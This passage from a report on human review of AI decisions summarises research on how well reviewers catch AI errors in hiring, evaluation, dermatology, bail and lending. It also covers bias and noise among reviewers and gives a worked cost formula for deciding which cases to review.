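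The type of task also mattered. The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, had a positive average (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 results, that average was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was significantly higher than the average for decisions. The researchers' explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over while a person supplies the idea. In decision tasks, the person and the AI usually both do the whole job, and the person then has to choose between two answers.

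These experiments mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference is not good evidence of a decline. The second figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers did not test the AI alone.

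The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments might explain this. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. Its authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

Companies also want more from review than average accuracy. Reviewers who slightly lower average accuracy could still prevent the few mistakes that do the most damage, but neither analysis shows whether they do.

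### Choosing between equally good applicants

Errors can be harder to notice in hiring, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable in each individual case. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people selected candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants worked alone, and others received recommendations from a simulated language model that was either neutral or racially biased to varying degrees.

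*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI, but moved towards the group a biased model favoured. They chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a later paper on bias in language models. HR Dive reports that even moderately biased recommendations produced a preference, which could be for White or non-White candidates.

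The equal rates without AI are the most important part of the result. As a group, these participants showed no racial preference until they used biased software, which suggests that fair-minded recruiters may not cancel out the bias of a company's software.

The experiment does not measure how often reviewers catch errors, because no single choice was wrong. When two candidates are equally good, following the recommendation does the employer no harm and is a sensible way to break the tie. The discrimination appears only when the choices are considered together, as it did with the hospital software. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, which may give recruiters more reason than the participants had to depart from a biased recommendation, but also more ways to justify following it.

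### When the AI gives written reasons

Researchers led from Harvard Business School tested whether people spot mistakes more easily when software explains its recommendations. The study involved 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) presented the first results, and a fuller paper of the same title (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

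The evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should advance to the next round. The researchers randomly varied the help the evaluators received. In one condition they had none, in another GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each entry, and in a third it also wrote a rationale.

Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI help, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or rejecting it on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts.

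That difference makes sense because an evaluator can check whether an entry lacks a required document by looking for it. When the AI's stated reason is that the idea is not original enough, she has nothing to look up, and a fluent explanation may settle her doubts even if it has little to do with how the model reached its recommendation.

Experts responded much like everyone else, although Lane and colleagues had reasons to expect them to be more resistant, since they know the field and trust their own judgement. The mouse-tracking results were more hopeful. Evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale. But the clicks may not have caused the overrides, because an evaluator who already doubts a recommendation has more reason to click around.

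*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later analysis by the same team, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without it. Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions further. The rationales also appeared to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries that had high potential.

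The newest version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality but rationales did not. Evaluators with rationales made fewer "productive overrides", or correct departures from a bad recommendation, and rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In the terms used for the retailer, the catch rate fell. The versions differ on whether AI with rationales is better than no AI, but in neither did rationales improve on a bare recommendation.

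The expert panel is an imperfect standard because nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one might make better recommendations, so agreeing with it would do less harm, but it would probably also write more convincing rationales for its remaining mistakes.

### Doctors and lay people look at skin

Medical images are useful for testing whether reviewers notice AI errors because the right answer is known. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right about ten and wrong about two.

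Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The gain depended on what participants saw along with the AI's prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
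| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Participants who read the written explanation did best overall but were the worst at resisting the AI's mistakes. The explanation made people follow the AI more, which helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once the AI was wrong in about 39% of cases. A manager who looked only at the last column would conclude that explanations help reviewers and miss the harm they do when the AI is wrong.

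The explanations rarely included invented symptoms. They tended to cite real warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape, in photographs where the sign was faint or ambiguous. Being told that a mole has an irregular border may lead a reader to see one.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the doctors were resilient, and Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report for MIT News, that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

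The result is less reassuring than it seems, because doctors who are right about one case in nine on their own have little accuracy to lose when the AI misleads them. A doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion can also still miss the right diagnosis. The AI was right about four times in five, yet the doctors' first diagnosis was right only a third of the time with its help. They must have put fewer than half of its right answers first, though they often listed them second or third. Their apparent resistance to its mistakes may partly be a reluctance to follow the AI at all.

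On the same task, 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise helps. Among lay people, those who never got a case right when the AI was wrong had also started out less accurate than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

### Which remedies raise the catch rate?

A remedy can change how often reviewers agree with the AI without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that finding errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether she can act on them. Most remedies don't change any of these conditions.

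Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong, according to a 2021 experiment described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study in a clinical setting, reports that even an accurate explanation can persuade people to accept the AI's wrong conclusion.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, AI improved people's performance, compared with working alone, by more when it explained its answers. But the AI usually outperformed people in decision tasks, so explanations could produce that gain just by making people agree with it more often, as they did with the photographs of moles.

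Explanations help more when they make a mistake easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a 2023 study in which researchers changed the effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation, and concluded that this could reduce overreliance. For the retailer, a sentence such as "no customer service experience found" is useful if it links to the place in the CV where the software looked. The recruiter can then see within seconds that the software overlooked nine years at a hotel desk. A paragraph on the applicant's "limited fit" gives her no specific claim to check.

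An explanation can also reveal that the software uses a factor it should not. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made loan decisions using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. The AI's recommendations were the most profitable ones, so a lender interested only in repayment would consider these overrides mistakes, but a lender that wants to avoid discrimination would not. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Reviewers whose company pays them for results may also avoid explanations that could reveal discrimination.

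If a recruiter writes down her opinion of a candidate before she sees the AI's score, the score cannot anchor that opinion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes the wider idea, called *cognitive forcing*, in which the software withholds its recommendation so that the person has to think about the case.

The dermatology experiments compared showing participants the AI's suggestion from the start, in half the conditions, with asking for their own judgement first, in the other half. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both doctors and lay people. The share of lay participants who were right only when the AI was right was 8.4 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion first, though the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. Among doctors who received written explanations, the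 share was 19 points higher if they saw the suggestion first. Based on these results, Xu and colleagues recommend that people make their own judgement first.

That recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. Judging first seems to reduce blind agreement, but it has not been shown to make decisions more accurate overall. It also gives the company a record of what the recruiter thought before the software influenced her, a practical advantage that the experiment did not measure. However, it takes more time.

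A more radical version gives only the evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), where participants judged houses from features such as age and kitchen quality, people with this design made more use of the evidence. But the software still influenced what they paid attention to, and when the evidence pointed the wrong way, many of them followed it to a wrong decision.

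Software can display a confidence figure with each recommendation so that the recruiter looks harder at the doubtful cases. This works only if the figure is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations marked 80% certain are right. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which badly calibrated figures made people rely on AI less appropriately, and people had difficulty detecting the poor calibration. In the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, showing the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

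The reviewer's own confidence matters too, because a recruiter who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague. Among the primary care doctors, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy when they worked without AI (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations from a language model, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong.

**Warnings.** An "AI can make mistakes" notice does not show the recruiter which recommendations are wrong. If it led her to override another 5% of the 300 recommendations, chosen more or less at random, she would correct about 2 more of the 40 wrong ones and reverse about 13 more of the 260 right ones.

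*Too Late to Prune* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of teams that develop ideas with an AI assistant. In the model, a warning makes the team take fewer of the assistant's ideas seriously. Since the team would have screened those ideas anyway, the warning reduces reliance proportionally more than quality, and it never improves quality. A recruiter is in a different position because she has to decide on every applicant, not just pick the best idea. A specific warning, such as that the software gives hotel experience too little weight, might serve her better because she would know where to look.

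### How experiments differ from a working day

Participants in the dermatology experiments judged 12 photographs each. A recruiter on her 280th file is more tired and has had far longer to get used to the software, so the experiments may overstate how many errors people catch at work. But most participants had little to lose if they were wrong, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may take more care.

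Errors were also common in the experiments. The AI was wrong about one in six photographs of moles, so an attentive participant could learn to doubt it. If a company's software is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer may not see an error for days, and these studies provide little evidence about whether she would still be looking for one.

Results also depend on who the reviewers are. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, benefited less from AI than other participants. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 for a business problem and worked in three very different ways under the same "human in the loop" arrangement. An average catch rate can hide one reviewer who finds most errors and another who finds none. Reviewers also differ in their preferences and in how consistently they apply them.

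The experiments used older models than companies can buy today. The MIT Solve evaluators and the consultants used GPT-4, and its image version wrote the explanations of skin photographs. Journal research trails the market by a year or two. More capable software should make fewer mistakes, which improves the outcome for most applicants, but reviewers may find the remaining mistakes harder to recognise.

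There is less evidence from workplaces, and the performance of the hospital's doctors and of the hiring managers in the ICO's study gives little reason to think reviewers do better there.

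## How does subjectivity enter when people review?

A recruiter who reads every file carefully still has to decide how much an applicant's nine years at a hotel front desk should count for a job at a retailer. A colleague with the same file and score may decide differently, even though neither has overlooked anything. Reading more carefully will not remove that difference, and in some decisions a company would not want to remove it.

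### Three entry points

Personal judgement enters before any reviewer sees a case, because people choose what a system predicts, which traits count and where the thresholds lie. Most companies don't publish these choices. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a public example, the points table that Kentucky courts used for bail decisions from March 2011 to July 2013. Twelve questions about an arrested person produce a score from 0 to 24, meant to show the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, but a previous conviction for a violent crime adds only 1. Scores up to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

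A man arrested while another case is pending (7 points) who has a previous misdemeanour conviction (2), one failure to appear in court (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13 points, which makes him a moderate risk. If he also cannot show a verified means of support, he gets one more point and becomes a high risk. The judge sees only the category, so she cannot tell that this point made the difference.

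From June 2011 the category mattered more, because a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release people at low or moderate risk without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes such a recommendation from the prediction behind it. A prediction estimates how likely misconduct is, while a recommendation adds a view about how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could have set the cutoff for the recommendation at 5 points or at 20 without changing anyone's score.

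A reviewer then decides which cases to look at closely. Suppose the retailer's recruiter has time to phone 20 of the 300 applicants whose files she receives. If she phones those whose careers resemble her own, only they get a chance to explain a gap or a short job. She may judge every conversation fairly and still favour people like herself. The retailer's records would not show this, because leaving a recommendation unchanged is not recorded as a departure from it.

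Finally, the recruiter has to judge the case. Two recruiters may disagree about what a fact means, how much it matters, or how much doubt is enough to reject somebody. Companies usually mean this disagreement when they talk about subjectivity, and it is the easiest to measure, since they can give several people the same file.

### Bias and noise

Errors of judgement come in two forms. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the average error, such as a tendency to score everybody too high. *Noise* is the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. A standard formula shows how they add up:

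mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose an applicant's correct score is 60, and two recruiters give her 62 and 74. Their errors are 2 and 14, so the mean squared error is (4 + 196) / 2 = 100. Their average score is 68, so the bias is 8. Each score is 6 points from that average, so the noise is 6. The formula adds the squares of the bias and the noise, 64 + 36, which also gives 100.

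If the retailer removed the bias by teaching both recruiters to deduct 8 points, they would score her 54 and 66, and the error would fall to 36. If it removed the noise instead, both would score her 68, and the error would be 64. Bias is the larger problem in this example, but an applicant may feel the noise more, because if recruiters invite everyone they score at 70 or above, only one of them would invite her.

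Noise does not cancel out over many decisions, because wrongly inviting one applicant does not compensate another who was wrongly rejected. Fixed software gives the same file the same score every time, so its errors are all bias, although a language model may add noise. A recruiter who overrides the software may reduce the bias but increase the noise, so the total error can rise or fall.

A company can measure noise by comparing its employees' judgments with each other, without knowing the right answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe such a *noise audit* at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). The company's underwriters, who set insurance prices, independently priced the same realistic but invented cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average price. In a typical pair, one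 underwriter might ask for $9,500 and the other for $16,700.

Such a gap can cost the company money, since a price that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low may not cover the claims. The audit could not show which underwriter was right, and its figure comes from one company, so the retailer cannot use it to estimate how much its recruiters' judgments vary. The executives' guess is a more general warning that an organisation can overlook large differences for years, because underwriters rarely see a colleague price the same case and recruiters rarely see a colleague assess the same candidate.

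### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Researchers need data on outcomes as well as disagreements to tell whether discretion makes decisions better or worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses both kinds of data from 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red by predicted performance. Hiring managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could still choose whom to hire.

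After a location introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer than comparable ones hired without it. That mattered to these firms because half of all completed jobs lasted 99 days or less, and new employees spent their first weeks in paid training.

The researchers then counted *exceptions*, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red one while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. They divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible for that group of applicants. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over six greens for that yellow, which makes six exceptions. If the manager had hired all five yellows, he or she would have passed over ten greens for each, making 50 exceptions, the maximum. The exception rate is therefore 6 out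 of 50, or 12%. The average across the firms was 22%.

Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) hired people who stayed in the job 6% to 7% less time. This held among managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they had relevant information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

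A manager might hire a yellow because that month's greens were unusually weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

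The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised hourly output, which they knew for about a quarter of the hires. This is some evidence against the possibility that the managers knowingly accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

The researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, a gap that also matters for the retailer. A yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined therefore looked like an exception. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also wasn't an experiment, so the managers differed in ways that nobody controlled.

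The finding still applies to the retailer's recruiter, because customer service work is similar to the jobs in the study. When she invites the applicant with 63 points against the software's advice, the average result of such decisions suggests she is probably making a mistake. The evidence is weaker for jobs that involve teamwork or complex tasks, where an interviewer may learn more that a test misses. The managers in the study also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to find out when they had been wrong.

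### Judges who overrode a risk score

An average can hide people who are good at overriding software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such people among 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The setting is a court, but every company with reviewers also faces the question of whether some of them override well. The judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Software recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges departed from its recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

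The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Counting how many released defendants missed court or were rearrested would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are rearrested. The researchers would compare that group with the 80 defendants who have the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of the lowest-risk 80 would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but preferred to release more people would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

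As in the New York bail study, outcomes are missing for the defendants whom the judge jailed, and the researchers again used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate them. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers compared judges' release rates in this group with the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm.

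By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the *Review of Economic Studies* version and add that the better judges also outperformed the algorithm on fairness.

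A company would want to be able to recognise such people, but in this court it would have been hard to do so from a CV. The successful judges had about the same experience, political affiliations and demographic profile as the others, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

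The successful judges differed from the less successful ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the less successful judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, these are facts about the person that a formula has missed. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail the next low-risk defendants, whose cases were unrelated. A recruiter whose last unconventional choice quit after a week may react the same way to the next hotel receptionist.

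These judges worked under conditions familiar to many reviewers. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The study does not show whether more time with the defendant would have helped them or added irrelevant impressions.

It also gives little help to a company that hopes to reserve overrides for its best people. The researchers could estimate the share of good judges, but even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. A retailer with three recruiters and a few hundred files would find it much harder to identify its best reviewers.

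Some evidence is more favorable to discretion. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers, who supervise people released from prison and can depart from the supervision level a risk tool suggests. When officers chose closer supervision than the tool recommended, fewer people reoffended. This result is useful to a parole service, but it doesn't establish that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced reoffending regardless of who received it.

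### One recommendation, unequal responses

Differences between reviewers can also lead to different outcomes for different groups of people, even if no reviewer treats anyone differently because of race. For example, if judges had followed Kentucky's 2011 law in every case, pretrial release among low- and moderate-risk people would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

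An earlier version of Albright's paper examined who benefited. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to get lenient bail, which required no payment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation, before and after the law took effect. With risk scores taken into account, the recommendation raised the share receiving lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

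Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges in Kentucky work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less after the law. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial gap shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Albright does not establish why these judges responded less. They may have had more experience, or they may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if someone they released committed a crime.

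The racial estimates warrant some caution because the law also required judges to consider the risk categories, which some had not done before, and part of the measured effect may come from that change. In the 2025 version, Albright corrects for this and estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for cases near the high-risk threshold. That version's abstract and conclusion omit the racial comparison. Both versions concern leniency, and more lenient decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

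For a company, the mechanism matters more than the exact size of the gap. Suppose the retailer has two offices with the same software and policy. Recruiters in one office often overrule the software when it recommends rejecting an applicant, and recruiters in the other almost never do. If more older applicants apply to the second office, older applicants will do worse overall, even though an auditor who checked each office separately might find nothing wrong.

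In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Those advised by the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, but their own preferences still affected the result.

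That last finding complicates the usual advice to fix the software first. A fairer system helped, but people could still reintroduce some of the unfairness its designers had removed. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that a policy asking reviewers to watch for discrimination has to tell them what to do when fairness conflicts with those interests. The decisions in the experiment were simulated.

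### When a departure is not an error

All these comparisons assume that there is a right answer. That assumption is reasonable for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They point out that criminal sentencing is different, because judges may pursue several aims at once and a risk score usually covers only some of them. The score can still affect the sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores.

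Many appeals to companies resemble sentencing more than bail. Suppose a lender's software correctly estimates that a customer has a 30% chance of missing her next payments, and the lender automatically refuses to extend her loan. She writes that her employer has closed, she has two children, and she starts a new job in six weeks. The job is new information that bears on the estimate, because it makes repayment more likely. The rest of her letter is a request for mercy. Even if her children make no difference to the risk, the lender may decide that a household with children should get more time.

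A reviewer who grants the extension for that reason is not claiming that the software made a mistake. But if the lender counted only missed payments, her decision could appear in its statistics as a wrongful override. An appeals desk that allowed only factual corrections would be more consistent, but it would turn away many of the people with the most reason to appeal. Hardship is often unusual, and nobody can list every form in advance.

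The argument against leaving mercy to individual reviewers is that they can easily distribute it unfairly. They may show it to customers who write well or whose troubles resemble the reviewer's own. Another customer with the same problem may get nothing because they are ashamed of it or because their letter reaches a stricter reviewer. A company therefore needs a way to keep the discretion it wants without accepting every difference between its reviewers.

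One practical test is whether the reviewer can state her reason, and whether she and her colleagues would apply it to the next similar case. "The customer has a signed contract for a job that starts within two months" passes, since another reviewer can check the contract and give the next customer the same extension. "She seemed sincere" fails because two reviewers could read the same letter and disagree, with neither able to show the other wrong. A decision that depends on whether the reviewer opened the letter before or after lunch also fails, because no one would defend that as a reason.

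A reviewer could pass this test while favouring applicants from her old university, provided she did so consistently and said so. The judges who attached importance to race also told the researchers about it. A reason must therefore also be one that the law and the company allow. An experienced recruiter, meanwhile, may fail the test because she has noticed something real that she cannot yet put into words. She could ask another question to follow up on the impression, and base her decision on the answer.

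If the same reason keeps coming up, reviewers no longer need discretion to handle it. A lender that grants an extension to everyone with a signed job contract can ask about job contracts on the application form, which also helps customers who would never have appealed.

### What can reduce the noise

Written criteria are the obvious first step, and they take less work than most alternatives because managers write them once. But they work only as far as people read them in the same way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) contains an example from a task unrelated to applicants. Two researchers used written criteria to decide which studies to include in a literature review. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on full texts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete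 agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

One of their criteria required "enough" detail, and recruiters' guidelines tend to use the same word. "Enough customer service experience" leaves the hotel receptionist's case open, while "two years of daily contact with customers, in any industry" decides it in her favour. But a precise rule that is badly chosen is wrong for everyone. If the retailer required two years in a call centre, its recruiters would agree about the receptionist and reject her every time, which in the formula means less noise but more bias.

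A company can also ask reviewers to rate each requirement separately before they form an overall view. Otherwise a strong first impression, such as from an impressive employer, may raise the scores for everything else. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes an early trial in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he redesigned an interview that had predicted very little about recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each one before moving on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old general impressions had. So did an intuitive overall rating when interviewers gave it last.

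This is encouraging for recruiters who fear that structure will leave no room for their experience, because the procedure delays their intuition but still allows it. However, the interviewers disliked the new procedure, and Kahneman is describing his own invention. Separate ratings also take longer, and when a file contains little information, they may only make a guess look like a measurement. For example, a recruiter cannot sensibly score "patience" from a CV.

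Requiring reviewers to record a reason adds a minute or two per case. None of the field studies above tested whether this makes decisions more accurate, and a reviewer can write a respectable reason for a choice she made on impulse. The record is more useful to her colleagues, who can see how she handled the last customer with a job contract and decide whether they agree.

The effect of asking reviewers for a reason depends largely on when the company asks. Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendation worked partly by changing who would take the blame, because a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if something went wrong. A company that requires reasons only for overrides adds to this incentive to agree, because agreeing with the software becomes both safer and quicker. Requiring a reason whether reviewers agree or override avoids that, but they have to type more.

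A second reviewer reduces noise by a predictable amount if she judges independently. If recruiters' scores typically vary by 6 points around their average, as in the earlier example, noise² is 36. Averaging two independent scores halves it to 18. The bias stays at 8 points, so the mean squared error falls from 100 to 82, while the reading time doubles. If the second recruiter sees her colleague's score first, she may move towards it, and her score then adds little information.

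Yes-or-no decisions cannot be averaged, so the company has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. Uber required two employees to agree before it deactivated a driver, which gave the driver the benefit of the doubt. The same rule would work against an applicant if the retailer required two recruiters to agree before overriding a rejection, because the rejection would stand if they disagreed.

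## Which decisions should a person review, and how much time does that take?

Having two recruiters score every file doubles the reading time, and many companies won't pay for even one reader per file, so they have to choose which outputs a person reviews. They can make part of that choice by calculation, using estimates of what a review costs, how many mistakes it corrects and how many it introduces.

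### When a review pays for itself

The retailer's earlier count treated every error as equally bad. A company that can put a price on its errors can compare the benefit of a review with its cost. Reviewing a case pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* + *w*

The left side is the average loss a reviewer prevents by correcting wrong outputs. The right side is the average loss she causes by changing correct ones, plus the cost of her time. The table defines the letters, some of which differ from those in the earlier count, and gives values for a hypothetical lender that decides on 10,000 loan applications a month.

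| Letter | Meaning | Lender's value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the output is wrong | 5% |
| *c* | Catch rate | 40% |
| *L* | Loss avoided by correcting a wrong output | €2,000 |
| *f* | Wrongful override rate | 3% |
| *M* | Loss from a wrongful override | €1,000 |
| *w* | Cost of the review | €5, or ten minutes at €30 an hour |

Corrected errors are worth 0.05 × 0.4 × 2,000 = €40 per application. Wrongful overrides cost 0.95 × 0.03 × 1,000 = €28.50. After paying the reviewer €5, the lender gains €6.50 per application, or €65,000 a month.

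If the reviewers catch only 30% of the wrong outputs, the corrections are worth €30, and the lender loses €3.50 per application instead of gaining. The lender breaks even at a catch rate of 33.5%. Few companies know their catch rate that precisely, though they can estimate it by giving reviewers cases with known answers.

The reviewer's time is a small part of the cost of review. Wrongful overrides cost the lender almost six times as much, so reducing their rate from 3% to 2% would save €9.50 per application, more than the reviewer's time costs. Hurrying reviewers is risky because the extra mistakes could cost more than the time saved. Allowing only three minutes per file would save €3.50, but if the catch rate then fell from 40% to 30%, the lender would lose €10 and no longer gain anything from review.

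An average error rate can also hide which cases most need review. Suppose the software is wrong about 15% of the 2,000 applications with scores near the threshold and 2.5% of the other 8,000. The overall error rate is still 5%, but reviewing one of the 2,000 gains €89.50 on average, while reviewing one of the 8,000 loses €14.25. By reviewing only the 2,000, the lender would gain €179,000 a month, compared with €65,000 from reviewing all 10,000, and would need a fifth of the time. However, 200 wrong outputs a month would remain among the 8,000 unreviewed applications.

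### What the calculation omits

The lender would normally enter its own losses for *L* and *M*. Wrongly refusing a good borrower may cost it a few hundred euros in interest, while the borrower may lose the flat she was about to buy. A lender that counts only the interest will conclude that mistaken refusals are hardly worth reviewing. It can add an amount for the borrower's loss, but setting that amount is another value judgment for senior managers.

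Some duties apply even when review loses money. If the GDPR gives a borrower the right to human intervention, she has that right even when reviewing her case loses the lender €14.25. If the applicants wrongly refused by a lender's software are mainly women, arguing that finding the mistakes was too expensive would be a poor defence.

An average can also obscure rare disasters. A mean loss of €2,000 might come from hundreds of minor mistakes and one that ruins a family, and a company may reasonably pay more to prevent the ruinous kind than the amount the formula gives.

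The omissions can favour spending either more or less on reviewers. A reviewer who notices that the software misreads payslips from one large employer can prevent thousands of later mistakes, but *L* covers only the file she is reviewing. However, a company that reviews everything may put off repairing its software because it expects the reviewers to deal with the consequences.

### How many reviewers it takes

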